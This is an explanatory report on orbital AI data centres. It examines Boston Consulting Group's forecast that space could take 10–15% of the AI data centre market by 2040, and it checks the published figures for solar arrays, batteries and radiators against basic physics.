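# Boston Consulting Group's forecast that one in eight AI workloads will run in space by 2040

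## What a data centre in orbit is and why companies want one

A space-based data centre is a satellite, or a group of satellites, that carries AI chips and does computing for users on Earth or for other satellites. Solar panels power the chips, and radio or laser links carry data in and out. Engineers have discussed computing in orbit for decades, but the kind of chip that fills AI data centres on the ground first went into orbit in November 2025, on a satellite the size of a small refrigerator. Companies now plan to launch thousands of much larger satellites. One plan is for a million satellites, which would handle AI workloads (the computing jobs involved in building and running AI models) without drawing on power grids on Earth.

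### Training, inference and units of power

On Earth, an AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips, with equipment to power, connect and cool them. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from Nvidia. Google also designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model. Thousands of chips process the training data together for weeks, and after each small step they exchange results and adjust the model's internal numbers, so they need very fast connections to one another. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers, images or other output. Each request usually needs only a few chips and doesn't depend on other requests, so an operator can spread inference across many separate machines. This difference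 matters a lot in orbit, because each satellite is a separate machine.

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw. An American home draws slightly more than one kilowatt on average over a year. A megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) would supply about 800 such homes, and a gigawatt (a million kilowatts) about 800,000. "A gigawatt of compute" means AI chips and servers that together draw one gigawatt.

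Inside the building, the chips sit in cabinets called racks. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite*, one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws around 140 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would run about 7,000 of them (author's calculation). According to the same article, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has designed a computing satellite called AI1 that would supply its chips with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, which is about the power one rack draws.

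### The path of one job

Google has already run a simple AI job in orbit from end to end. Project Suncatcher, its research effort on computing in space, launched a prototype satellite on 1 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, reported that Google sent the satellite a written prompt through a ground station, an antenna site that can communicate with a satellite while it passes overhead. A TPU on board ran Gemma 4, one of Google's openly available models, which wrote a haiku. The satellite sent the poem down as it flew over Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic.

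The satellite carries four TPUs but generates at most one kilowatt, so it can use only one chip at a time. Stanciuc says a run lasts about 20 minutes and is limited by power. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026), written before the haiku, said 15 minutes and gave heat as the reason. Power and heat may well both limit the run.

At an altitude of 600 km, a lone satellite like this one moves at about 7.6 km a second and stays in view of any one ground station for at most about ten minutes at a time. Between passes, requests are held on the ground and finished answers are held on board. Operators can shorten these delays by building more ground stations or by linking satellites so that one of them is always in view of a station.

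SpaceX has chosen to link its computing satellites by laser, as it already does with Starlink, its network of roughly 11,000 satellites that provides internet access. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, SpaceX's filings say the answer to a request would travel by laser from the computing satellite through neighbouring satellites to Starlink, and from there to a ground station. The request would presumably take the same route up. In its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, an attachment to its licence application, SpaceX asks for radio frequencies on the computing satellites only for limited backup use.

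The distances add little delay compared with the several seconds a chatbot can take to write a long answer. A signal covers 600 km in two milliseconds, and a relay across 6,000 km of laser links takes another 20 (author's calculation).

### Orbits with almost no night

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. At 600 km, roughly the altitude that the technology site Notebookcheck gives for AI1, a satellite circles the Earth every 97 minutes. In most orbits at that height, it spends up to 35 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. A computing satellite would have to stop computing for about a third of the time or carry heavy batteries.

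The dawn-dusk orbit avoids nearly all of this. It follows the line between the Earth's day and night sides, so the satellite is always above places where the Sun is rising or setting. The Earth's shadow points directly away from the Sun, so the satellite flies around it.

A satellite can stay above the day-night line because the Earth bulges at the equator. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, the orbit would keep a fixed direction in space as the Earth moved around the Sun, and within three months a satellite that began above the line would be passing over the noon and midnight sides. The extra pull of the bulge slowly turns the orbit. For a satellite that passes close to both poles, at about 98 degrees to the equator, the orbit turns just under one degree a day, which is the rate at which the Earth goes around the Sun. Engineers call such an orbit sun-synchronous.

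A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit gets nearly continuous sunlight. At 600 km, because the Earth's axis tilts, it passes through the edge of the Earth's shadow for up to 20 minutes per orbit during about three months of the year. It spends about 4% of the year in the dark (author's calculation). Satellites in higher orbits spend less time in shadow. SpaceNews' *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation* gives a figure of more than 99% sunlight for the higher sun-synchronous orbits in SpaceX's application.

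SpaceX also asked for orbits at 30 degrees to the equator, where satellites pass through Earth's shadow, and it would use those satellites to handle peaks in demand.

### What attracts companies, and what stands in the way

Solar power is the main attraction, since panels in a dawn-dusk orbit get almost constant sunlight, with no weather to block it. A satellite also needs no grid connection, which matters to companies that face long waits for power on Earth. It occupies no land and, according to NVIDIA's *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space*, uses no fresh water for cooling. Notebookcheck lists freedom from zoning permits among the advantages SpaceX sees. A data centre in orbit also has no nearby residents, whereas those on the ground have met a backlash from residents and politicians, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI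 infrastructure*.

Some of the people building these satellites also promise that orbit will be cheaper. Musk said in January 2026 that space would be the lowest-cost place for AI within three years. Philip Johnston, who runs the startup Starcloud, expects nearly all new data centres to be built in space within ten years, and his company projects energy costs ten times lower than on land, including launch. Both men have a commercial interest in their forecasts, and energy is only part of the cost of computing. Jeff Thornburg, chief executive of Portal Space Systems, has warned that the large, heavy solar arrays would be expensive to carry into space, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

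One difficulty is that every panel, radiator and chip must be launched by rocket. Launch is still a large expense, even though Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that SpaceX has cut its launch costs by 95% since 2008, to about $1,000 per kilogram. Cooling is also difficult because there is no air or water around the satellite to carry heat away, so heat can leave only as infrared light from panels called radiators. Radiation can flip bits in a chip's memory and corrupt data without warning, and no technician can replace a part that fails.

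Companies disagree about how hard the cooling is. SpaceX advertises "superior cooling" on *Starmind*, the web page for its computing satellites, arguing that a satellite needs no chillers, fans or cooling towers. Google calls cooling "a crucial research challenge", and Travis Beals, who leads its Project Suncatcher, said the radiators are among the heaviest components of the prototype.

### From early proposals to Starcloud-1

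Proposals for large industrial systems in orbit go back to the mid-twentieth century, when writers such as Isaac Asimov popularised the idea of solar power stations in space. Separately, US military planners in the 1980s proposed Brilliant Pebbles, a missile defence programme whose spacecraft would process data on board without waiting for a network on the ground. The US Space Development Agency began to revive that approach in 2019.

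These military systems would have computed mainly for their own missions. The first widely cited plan for large AI data centres in orbit came in September 2024, when the startup Lumen Orbit, now called Starcloud, published a white paper proposing several gigawatts of computing. The company's long-term design is a 5-gigawatt data centre with solar and cooling panels about 4 km long and 4 km wide.

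The first test, Starcloud-1, was much smaller. It weighs about 60 kg and carries one Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used in data centres on Earth. According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, a SpaceX rocket launched it on 2 November 2025. Before the launch, NVIDIA expected it to offer 100 times more GPU computing power than any earlier space mission.

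In December 2025 the satellite was used for both inference and training. For inference, it ran Gemma and sent the replies to the ground. Gemma is separate from Google's flagship model, Gemini, and much smaller, though Starcloud describes the test as running "a version of Gemini". For training, the satellite trained a version of nanoGPT, a miniature language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Starcloud calls this the first time a spacecraft had trained a large language model. The result is good evidence that a standard data centre chip can survive launch and do useful work in orbit, at least for some weeks. It is weak evidence about training at scale, because nanoGPT fits on a single chip and the run did not test the fast connections between chips that training a leading model requires.

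Starcloud-1 also has far less power than the satellites that companies now propose, which would supply 100 kilowatts or more. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so a 100-kilowatt satellite could run more than 140 of them. At full draw, Starcloud-1 weighs about 86 kg per kilowatt of computing, and a 100-kilowatt satellite built in the same proportions would weigh 8.6 tonnes. SpaceX's figure for AI1 is 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14 kg per kilowatt, which would be 1.4 tonnes for 100 kilowatts (author's calculations). SpaceX's figure comes from a design, and the company expects to begin large-scale production in late 2027 at the earliest.

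### The main entrants

SpaceX has the largest plan. On 30 January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites, for permission to launch up to one million data-centre satellites. The FCC agreed that November, but limited them to altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km, where SpaceX had asked for up to 2,000 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and built a prototype with the satellite company Planet, which Beals called "a very minimal test". It plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, applied in March 2026 to launch 51,600 satellites under the name Project Sunrise. Starcloud applied for up to 88,000 in February 2026 and raised $250 million in August from investors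 including Nvidia. China has announced a state-coordinated constellation of about 200,000 satellites that would process data in orbit and keep it under national control. The three American applications alone cover more than 1.1 million satellites, about a hundred times as many as Starlink has in orbit, but these are upper limits and the companies don't have to build that many.

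## What Boston Consulting Group forecast and how it arrived at one in eight

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large American management consultancy, published its forecast twice in the summer of 2026. A white paper came first, in June. The main public account of it is Computer Weekly's *Cost the major barrier in AI’s race to space*, which appeared on 24 June and quotes several passages. On 27 August four of the firm's partners published an article with more of the numbers. Elbert, Werlé and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Based Data Centers*, made four main claims:

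- Data centres in orbit could become technically feasible at scale within five to ten years.
- They will cost more than data centres on Earth. The cost premium (the cost of computing in orbit divided by the cost of the same computing on Earth) is 2.5x to 3x today and falls to about 1.5x over the next decade.
- They will complement data centres on the ground, not replace them.
- By 2040 they could take 10% to 15% of the global AI data centre market, worth $240 billion to $320 billion a year in revenue.

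The phrase "one in eight AI workloads" comes from Computer Weekly's report and matches the midpoint of the 10% to 15% range, but that range is a share of revenue rather than workloads. If computing in orbit sells for 1.5 times the price on Earth, an eighth of the revenue corresponds to only about one-twelfth of the computing.

### What changed between June and August

Most of the numbers stayed the same between the two publications. In both, BCG put the launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram, the cost of launching a gigawatt of compute at roughly $30 billion, and the radiator area needed for a 100-kilowatt satellite at about 400 square metres.

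BCG also seems to have assumed the same satellite. At $1,500 per kilogram, $30 billion pays for launching 20,000 tonnes, or 20 kg for each kilowatt of computing (author's calculation). According to Computer Weekly, the satellites in the white paper would weigh about two tonnes and supply 100 to 150 kilowatts, which is also 20 kg per kilowatt at the low end of that power range. SpaceX's AI1 design is lighter, at about 14 kg per kilowatt by the company's own figure.

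The August article mostly adds detail. It gives the dollar figure for 2040 and the lower end of the market share, while Computer Weekly reported no dollar figure and only a share of "up to 15%". In June BCG calculated a failure rate of 30% "per constellation deployment". In August it calculated the cost premium for several failure rates between 30% and 5%, but didn't say over what period it counts failures. It also described a more optimistic case, with cheap launches on SpaceX's Starship rocket and larger satellites, in which the premium falls to 1.1x or 1.2x.

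BCG also gave a better explanation in August for keeping training on Earth. It wrote that training needs tightly linked chips, and more power in one place than satellites are likely to offer. Computer Weekly's account of the white paper instead lists training among the jobs that are sensitive to latency, or delay, but users don't wait for a response from a training run.

BCG's June and August statements about the main obstacle differ but can both be true. In June, writing about money, BCG called launch cost "the largest barrier to commercial viability". In August it looked at whether the technology works, rated launch as the constraint closest to being solved, and named cooling and in-orbit maintenance as the main bottlenecks.

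### Six technical constraints

To judge feasibility, BCG rated six constraints by technology readiness level, NASA's scale for how mature a technology is, from 1 (basic principle) to 9 (proven in operation). It also estimated how long each constraint would take to reach level 9.

| Constraint | Problem today | What could ease it | Level now | Years to level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | About $1,500 per kg | Fully reusable rockets such as Starship, at perhaps $100 per kg | 8 | 0–2 |
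| Cooling | A 100 kW satellite needs about 400 m² of radiator | Lighter radiators; cooling loops in which the coolant boils and condenses | 6 | 5–10 |
| Batteries | To work through the Earth's shadow, satellites need 5 to 10 times the capacity of today's space-grade cells | Better lithium-ion cells; dawn-dusk orbits | 7 | 2–5 |
| Radiation | Unprotected electronics can fail within 30 to 50 days | Space-qualified chips; layered shielding | 7 | 2–5 |
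| Connectivity | Radio links carry 1 to 10 gigabits per second | Laser links, which have exceeded 200 gigabits per second; higher radio frequencies | 7 | 2–5 |
| In-orbit maintenance | Operators replace satellites after 5 to 7 years and don't repair them | Robotic servicing; longer-lived parts | 4–5 | More than 10 |

Readiness levels don't measure price, which matters most for launch. BCG expects the launch technology in the first row to reach level 9 by 2028, but it gives no date for the $100 per kilogram price. In its "realistic" cost scenario, launch costs fall by 67% over five to ten years, to about $500 per kilogram (author's calculation).

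The battery row describes satellites that regularly pass through the Earth's shadow. According to Computer Weekly, the white paper's satellites would fly in a dawn-dusk orbit, so they would need much smaller batteries.

By contrast, the remedies in the radiation row look too weak. BCG says that space-qualified chips can improve resilience by up to two times and that shielding can extend operating life by up to 1.5 times. Even if the two effects multiply, electronics that would have failed after 30 to 50 days would last only 90 to 150 days (author's calculation), while a computing satellite has to work for years. Either the 30 to 50 days describes unusually fragile electronics, or operators will need much better protection than BCG lists.

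BCG leaves mass production out of the six constraints. It says that deployment would take tens of thousands of satellites, and that no operator has fully built the capacity to make that many. So "technically feasible at scale" seems to mean that the technology would be ready for a large fleet, not that the factories to build one would exist. BCG also separates feasibility from commercial success, as it did in June, when it wrote that solving the technical problems "does not establish whether doing so makes financial sense".

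### Feasible before anyone can repair a satellite

BCG expects data centres in orbit to be feasible at scale in five to ten years, but it expects in-orbit maintenance, one of the six constraints, to take more than ten. It also writes that overcoming all six "will establish technical feasibility". If feasibility required overcoming all six, it would come after 2036.

These statements are consistent if BCG regards repair as useful but not essential, which is the most plausible reading. Satellite operators already manage without repair by flying a satellite for five to seven years, bringing it down and launching another. Operators of computing satellites could do the same, especially since the chips would need replacing about every five years anyway, according to Computer Weekly. BCG's explanation for slow progress on maintenance supports this reading, because it says companies have little reason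 to invest in repair until there are many satellites to service. The large fleet would therefore have to come first.

Without repair, though, an operator can lose a whole satellite when one component fails. In BCG's realistic scenario, the cost premium is 1.8x with a failure rate of 30%, and falls to 1.5x only if the rate drops to 10%. The 1.5x at the top of BCG's article therefore depends on a large improvement in reliability before robots can make repairs. BCG also says that its cost comparison assumes the technical challenges have been overcome, but doesn't say whether those include maintenance. If they do, the 1.5x may come later than the decade BCG gives it.

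If the technology becomes feasible five to ten years after 2026, between 2031 and 2036, companies would have only four to nine years to expand it to 10% or more of the world market by 2040.

### From suitable work to a market share

BCG looked for work that benefits enough from being in orbit to justify the higher cost. It found three kinds: latency-tolerant inference, where users can wait for results, such as overnight document processing; computing that a state wants to keep out of foreign networks; and the processing of data that satellites collect. BCG describes the state and satellite work as relatively specialised. Latency-tolerant inference is much larger, and BCG expects it to make up 40% to 45% of the AI data centre market by 2030.

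BCG then forecasts a 10% to 15% share for orbit in 2040, without saying how much of the suitable work orbit would win. If latency-tolerant inference still makes up 40% to 45% of the market in 2040 and accounts for nearly all the computing revenue in orbit, orbit would have to win between 22% and 38% of that inference. If state and satellite work brought in a fifth of the revenue in orbit, the required share would fall to between 18% and 30% (author's calculations).

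The forecast probably depends more on the fraction of jobs that can wait that it sends to orbit, between a fifth and a third, than on any single engineering number. These jobs could also run in cheaper data centres on the ground, and BCG gives no reason why that many would go to orbit instead.

BCG also gives only one range for the market share and doesn't say which cost premium it goes with. Orbit would presumably win less work at 1.8x than at 1.1x, and perhaps far less, since many customers would compare prices.

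### Who said "one in eight"

Computer Weekly attributes the phrase "one in eight AI workloads running in space by 2040" to BCG in the summary under its headline. In the article itself, it gives BCG's figure as up to 15% of the market, "meaning one in eight AI workloads could be running in space".

One in eight is 12.5%, the midpoint of the 10% to 15% range that BCG published in August, and the phrase probably comes from that midpoint. The 15% figure alone would be closer to one in seven. BCG doesn't use the phrase in the August article. It may have used it in the white paper, or Computer Weekly may have worked it out.

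The phrase "one in eight" sounds firmer than the forecast. In August, BCG wrote that orbit "could" capture that share, in a passage about what would happen "if space-based data centers succeed". In the white paper, as quoted by Computer Weekly, BCG wrote more confidently that orbit "will most likely serve a meaningful but bounded share of the market by 2040", but that is a less specific claim than one workload in eight.

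### From revenue to computing

BCG gives the share both as a percentage and in dollars, which together imply a total market of $2.4 trillion a year if $240 billion is 10%, or about $2.1 trillion if $320 billion is 15% (author's calculations).

The two answers should be the same, and BCG doesn't explain the difference. In a $2.4 trillion market, a 15% share would be worth $360 billion, not $320 billion. BCG may have rounded its percentages. In a $2.13 trillion market, $240 billion is about 11%, which BCG could have rounded to 10%. It may also have assumed a bigger market in the case where orbit's share is smaller. For most purposes, "a little over $2 trillion" is close enough.

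Converting revenue into computing makes a bigger difference. Suppose customers spend $100 on AI computing in 2040, with $12.50 of it going to orbit, and a unit of computing costs $1 on Earth and $1.50 in orbit. They would get 87.5 units on Earth and 8.3 in orbit. The share of computing done in orbit would then be 8.7%, or between one in eleven and one in twelve (author's calculation).

If *s* is orbit's share of revenue and *p* is its price relative to Earth, its share of computing is (*s*/*p*) ÷ (*s*/*p* + 1 − *s*). The table shows the results for BCG's range at several relative prices (author's calculations). All of these prices except the equal-price case match cost premiums that BCG gives for different scenarios.

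| Price in orbit relative to Earth | Computing share at 10% of revenue | At 12.5% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same price | 10.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| 1.2x | 8.5% | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| 1.5x | 6.9% | 8.7% | 10.5% |
| 1.8x | 5.8% | 7.4% | 8.9% |

If computing in orbit is priced at 1.5 times computing on the ground, orbit would need 17.6% of the revenue to do one-eighth of the computing. Even the top of BCG's range is lower than that, so orbit would do less than one-eighth.

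This calculation assumes that prices follow costs, but they may not. An operator trying to win customers quickly could match prices on Earth and accept lower profits or a loss. One-eighth of the revenue would then buy one-eighth of the computing. A government determined to keep its data off foreign networks might pay well over 1.5 times the price on Earth, which would lower orbit's share of computing further.

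A share of workloads also differs from a share of computing, because a workload is a job and jobs vary enormously in size. Generating a long video takes far more computing than translating a paragraph, but each could count as one workload. Orbit's share of workloads would be smaller than its share of computing if it took mostly large jobs, and larger if it took mostly small ones. BCG gives no count of jobs, so its published figures can't show that one AI workload in eight will run in space. They support the narrower claim that data centres in orbit, if they succeed, could earn 10% to 15% of the market's revenue in 2040 and, at a price of 1.5x, do about 7% to 11% of its computing.

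### What BCG has not published

BCG's article gives results and some assumptions, but not the full model. Nobody outside the firm can change an input, such as the failure rate or the size of the market, and see how that affects the 10% to 15% figure.

BCG calls the range its "most likely scenario" without giving a probability. That scenario could still be improbable. If four scenarios had chances of 35%, 25%, 20% and 20%, the first would be the most likely but would probably not happen. BCG also doesn't describe the less likely scenarios for market share, so a reader can't tell whether they include one in which orbit gets almost no share.

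BCG also leaves out its forecast of total demand in 2040. Readers have to infer the figure of $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion, and BCG doesn't say how many gigawatts of computing it represents. Nor does BCG define the "AI data center market", which could mean what customers pay to rent chips or could include what they pay for AI services that run on them. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie does publish the capacity behind its forecast, about 395 gigawatts of new data centres on Earth between 2026 and 2040 in its base case. BCG gives no similar number, so anyone who wants to know how many satellites its forecast requires has to estimate the demand first.

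### BCG's interest in the subject

BCG sells advice to the space industry and to governments that spend money on it. Its web page *Space Sector* describes work for a European space agency that wanted to support an investment of several billion euros, and for a new military space organisation. Its clients have also included a large satellite manufacturer. In August 2025 it agreed to work with Novaspace, a space consultancy, on joint projects and "thought leadership", according to Consultancy.eu's *Boston Consulting Group and Novaspace sign strategic collaboration agreement* (2025). Consultancies publish thought leadership, including articles like the one on data centres, partly to attract clients.

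Thibault Werlé, who co-wrote the August article, had already co-written a BCG report on the space economy. In it he urged governments to "act swiftly", according to Consultancy.eu's *The Space 4.0 era*. *The Space 4.0 era* also reported that the low Earth orbit economy could add about €1 trillion to the world economy by 2040. In the August article, BCG similarly advises governments to prepare rules for data centres in orbit and to accept higher costs for some sensitive work, and it advises companies with sovereign data to look for partners early.

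This interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, and parts of it are unwelcome to space companies. BCG says computing in orbit will remain more expensive than on Earth, which contradicts Musk's forecast that it will soon be cheaper, and tells companies to keep building on the ground. But a consultancy with space clients benefits if those clients believe the market will be large, and the market share is the hardest part of the forecast for outsiders to check. BCG's engineering and cost figures are easier to test against satellites that companies have designed or flown.

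## Powering and cooling one satellite

BCG's satellite weighs about two tonnes, supplies at least 100 kilowatts to its chips and needs about 400 square metres of radiator. We can use basic physics to check whether these figures are consistent. The strength of sunlight limits how much power each square metre of solar array can produce, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law limits how much heat each square metre of radiator can lose at a given temperature. The array and radiator therefore have minimum sizes, which limit how light the satellite can be and so how little it can cost to launch.

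### The solar array

Above the atmosphere, a square metre of panel facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts. A silicon panel that turns 20% of that into electricity produces 272 watts per square metre, so a 100-kilowatt satellite needs at least 367 square metres of panel, nearly one and a half tennis courts (author's calculation).

The best space-grade cells reach about 30% efficiency, which would cut the area to 245 square metres. But *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, puts their price at $50 to $100 a watt, against $0.20 to $0.50 for commercial silicon. For 100 kilowatts, that is $5 million to $10 million, compared with $20,000 to $50,000 (author's calculation). Forethought thinks silicon is the right choice because the chips will be out of date in about five years, so cells that last fifteen would be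 wasted.

Silicon wears out faster under radiation. Forethought assumes that it loses 8% of its output each year, which leaves 66% after five years, so an array that must still deliver full power then has to be about one and a half times as large at launch. Gaps between cells, wiring and heat also reduce an array's output per square metre. To allow for this, Forethought uses the specifications of Starlink V3, SpaceX's newer communications satellite, whose array produces 50.4 kilowatts from 257 square metres and weighs 554 kg. At that rate, a new 100-kilowatt array would cover about 510 square metres and weigh 1.1 tonnes. One that still delivered 100 kilowatts after five years would cover about 810 square metres and weigh nearly 1.8 tonnes (author's calculations).

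That is a problem for lighter designs such as AI1, which SpaceX says would weigh only 1.4 tonnes per 100 kilowatts with everything included. SpaceX must therefore either be planning a much lighter array than Starlink V3's or expect the satellite's power to fall as it ages. Falling power may not matter much if some of the chips fail over the same period. Forethought also sketches a stripped-down silicon array that would weigh about 840 kg and still produce 100 kilowatts after five years.

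### What a third of the time in shadow costs

All those figures assume nearly constant sunlight. If the satellite spent a third of each 97-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow, it would need batteries to run the chips for those 32 minutes and a larger array to recharge the batteries during the other 65.

*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a design study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses an energy balance to size that larger array. If *f* is the fraction of time in sunlight and *η* is the fraction of stored energy the battery returns, the array has to produce 1 + (1 − *f*)/(*f* × *η*) times the power the satellite uses. With *f* at two-thirds and *η* at 90%, the array has to produce 1.56 times that power.

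The battery must deliver 54 kilowatt-hours in each orbit, but its capacity has to be much larger because batteries last longer if the operator drains only part of the charge each time. This one would go through about 27,000 cycles in five years. Turyshev puts the usable share of the charge at 30% to 80%. The table assumes cells that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram and still have 80% of their capacity at the end of the mission.

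| 100 kW satellite | Constant sunlight | One-third of each orbit in shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Array output needed in sunlight | 100 kW | 156 kW |
| Ideal array area at 20% efficiency | 367 m² | 571 m² |
| Energy from the battery per orbit | None | 54 kWh |
| Battery mass | None | 0.4–1.1 tonnes |

*(Author's calculations.)*

With an array like Starlink V3's, the extra panels would add another 0.6 tonnes. The shadow would add 1.0 to 1.7 tonnes in total, about as much as AI1's entire mass per 100 kilowatts. This is why nearly every design uses the dawn-dusk orbit.

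Even there, the satellite is in shadow for short periods during part of the year. A battery of about 260 kg would cover them, or the operator could pause the chips and lose about 4% of the year's computing (author's calculation). Pausing looks better for jobs that can wait.

### How a radiator loses heat

A satellite that uses 100 kilowatts has to get rid of about 100 kilowatts of heat, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount that a radiator can emit. The power a surface emits is proportional to its area and to the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

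*P* = *ε* × *σ* × *A* × *T*⁴

Here *P* is the power in watts, *A* is the emitting area in square metres and *T* is the temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The emissivity, *ε*, is the fraction of a perfect emitter's power that the surface emits at the same temperature, and *σ* is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. White radiator paint has an emissivity of about 0.92. At 20°C, or 293 kelvin, one square metre of it emits 385 watts from one face. A flat panel that emits from both faces loses twice as much.

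The panel also absorbs heat from the Earth's infrared light and from any sunlight that reaches it, directly or reflected off the Earth. Forethought subtracts 137 watts per square metre for this, which leaves 633 watts for a two-sided panel at 20°C.

Forethought's formula underestimates the heat absorbed from the Earth, because it applies the paint's low absorption of sunlight, 9%, to the Earth's infrared light. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. But the formula overestimates the heat from the Sun if the satellite is in a dawn-dusk orbit, where the panel can be kept edge-on to the Sun rather than with one face in full sunlight. A panel edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth would absorb roughly 110 watts, nearly all of it from the Earth (author's calculation), so 137 watts is a reasonable allowance despite the flawed formula.

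The next table gives the panel area needed to lose 100 kilowatts.

| Panel temperature | One-sided, nothing absorbed | One-sided, 137 W/m² absorbed | Two-sided, nothing absorbed | Two-sided, 137 W/m² absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 344 m² | 654 m² | 172 m² | 226 m² |
| 20°C | 260 m² | 404 m² | 130 m² | 158 m² |
| 40°C | 199 m² | 275 m² | 100 m² | 115 m² |
| 60°C | 156 m² | 198 m² | 78 m² | 87 m² |
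| 80°C | 123 m² | 148 m² | 62 m² | 67 m² |

*(Author's calculations, with an emissivity of 0.92.)*

Ideally the panel would run as hot as possible, but the chips limit its temperature. Heat flows on its own only from hotter to colder things, so the panel has to be cooler than the coolant, and the coolant cooler than the chip. According to Forethought, modern chips slow down at about 83 to 85°C, and the coolant usually runs 15 to 25 degrees below the chip, so coolant temperatures above 40 to 60°C are probably impractical. A heat pump, like the one in a refrigerator, could make the panel hotter than the chip, but Forethought looked at this briefly and thought it wasn't worth the trouble.

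### Testing the published radiators

BCG's figures of 100 kilowatts and 400 square metres work out to 250 watts per square metre. The law then gives the temperature at which a panel would lose that much heat. The same calculation works for AI1, whose radiator is 110 square metres in SpaceX's design, and for the International Space Station. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a cost study for the chip and data centre research firm SemiAnalysis, says that the station's 325 square metres of radiators remove 70 kilowatts.

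| Radiator | Heat lost per m² | Implied temperature if two-sided | Implied temperature if one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station, 70 kW | 215 W | −32°C | 14°C |
| BCG, 100 kW | 250 W | −26°C | 20°C |
| SpaceX AI1, 120 kW average | 1,091 W | 56°C | 119°C |
| SpaceX AI1, 150 kW peak | 1,364 W | 73°C | 139°C |

*(Author's calculations, with 137 W/m² absorbed.)*

BCG's figure fits a panel that emits from one face at about room temperature. A good two-sided panel of that size would have to be held at −26°C, much colder than the chips require. BCG may have counted both faces of a 200-square-metre panel or scaled up the space station's radiators, which perform almost as its figure implies. A two-sided panel at 20 to 40°C would need only 115 to 158 square metres, so BCG's radiator is probably 2.5 to 3.5 times larger than necessary.

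SpaceX's radiator has to be two-sided, because a one-sided panel would run at 119°C, too hot for any current AI chip to work. A two-sided panel would run at 56°C at average power, near the top of Forethought's range for the coolant, and at 73°C at peak power, well above that range. The satellite may only run at its peak for short periods, or SpaceX may be counting on chips that tolerate more heat.

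Pan (2026), in *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, an article published by the World Economic Forum, says that Musk wants to raise chip temperatures by 20% on the kelvin scale to halve the radiator's mass. The arithmetic is right, since radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature and 1.2 to the fourth power is about 2.1. But Pan points out that chips would run 50 to 70 degrees Celsius hotter, which today's chips wouldn't survive, and that current leakage and errors both rise steeply with temperature.

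### Why analysts disagree about cooling

BCG treats cooling as a main bottleneck, and Nishball and colleagues call it "the largest structural constraint for orbital compute". Pan, founder of the company Borrowing Arrows, argues that it may be the industry's biggest obstacle. Forethought thinks cooling is manageable. It estimates that a radiator could shed about 175 watts of heat per kilogram in a conservative design and 360 in a better one, and that radiators would make up only 2% to 5% of an orbital data centre's total cost.

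They agree on the physics. Pan also uses 633 watts per square metre at 20°C, which he takes from Starcloud's white paper. But he bases his mass estimate on the space station's radiator wings, which weigh about seven tonnes and reject 70 kilowatts, or 10 watts per kilogram. At that ratio, a one-megawatt data centre would need 100 tonnes of radiators to cool about 10 tonnes of computers.

Forethought's conservative radiator sheds 17.5 times as much heat per kilogram as the station's. About a factor of three comes from losing more heat per square metre, 633 watts instead of 215. Another factor of six comes from lower weight, about 3.6 kg per square metre instead of 21.5 (author's calculations). The first factor is fairly safe, because the station's cooling system is designed to keep a crew comfortable, and Forethought notes that the station's radiators run far colder than a computing satellite's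 would need to.

The estimates disagree mainly about the second factor. Forethought assumes carbon-fibre composite panels 1.5 mm thick and adds 50% to their mass for pumps, coolant loops and pipes, with no separate allowance for punctures. Over several years, small pieces of debris and natural dust will hit a large panel, and a single hole could drain a coolant loop. Turyshev shows that the chance of avoiding any puncture falls exponentially with area and time. Designers therefore have to divide the radiator into sections that they can shut off separately, and the extra valves and sensors add weight. Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10 kg per square metre, including that protection, and uses 5.

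At 5 kg per square metre and 77°C, Turyshev's radiator sheds about 100 watts of heat per kilogram (author's calculation). The best hardware evidence comes from carbon-composite radiators that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has built and tested on the ground. Forethought calculates from the results that a full system would shed around 90 watts per kilogram. That is seven to nine times the station's figure but only half of what Forethought assumes in its conservative case. Forethought acknowledges that radiators like the ones it describes haven't been proven in flight.

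The station's radiators have worked in orbit for many years, but they are heavy. No company has yet flown an AI satellite with a light radiator that can shed 100 kilowatts of heat. Starcloud-1 and Google's prototype each supply a kilowatt or less to their chips.

| Radiator for 100 kW | Watts per kg | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Space station hardware | 10 | 10 tonnes |
| Based on NASA ground tests | 90 | 1.1 tonnes |
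| Forethought, conservative | 175 | 0.6 tonnes |
| Forethought, better design | 360 | 0.3 tonnes |

*(Masses are the author's calculations.)*

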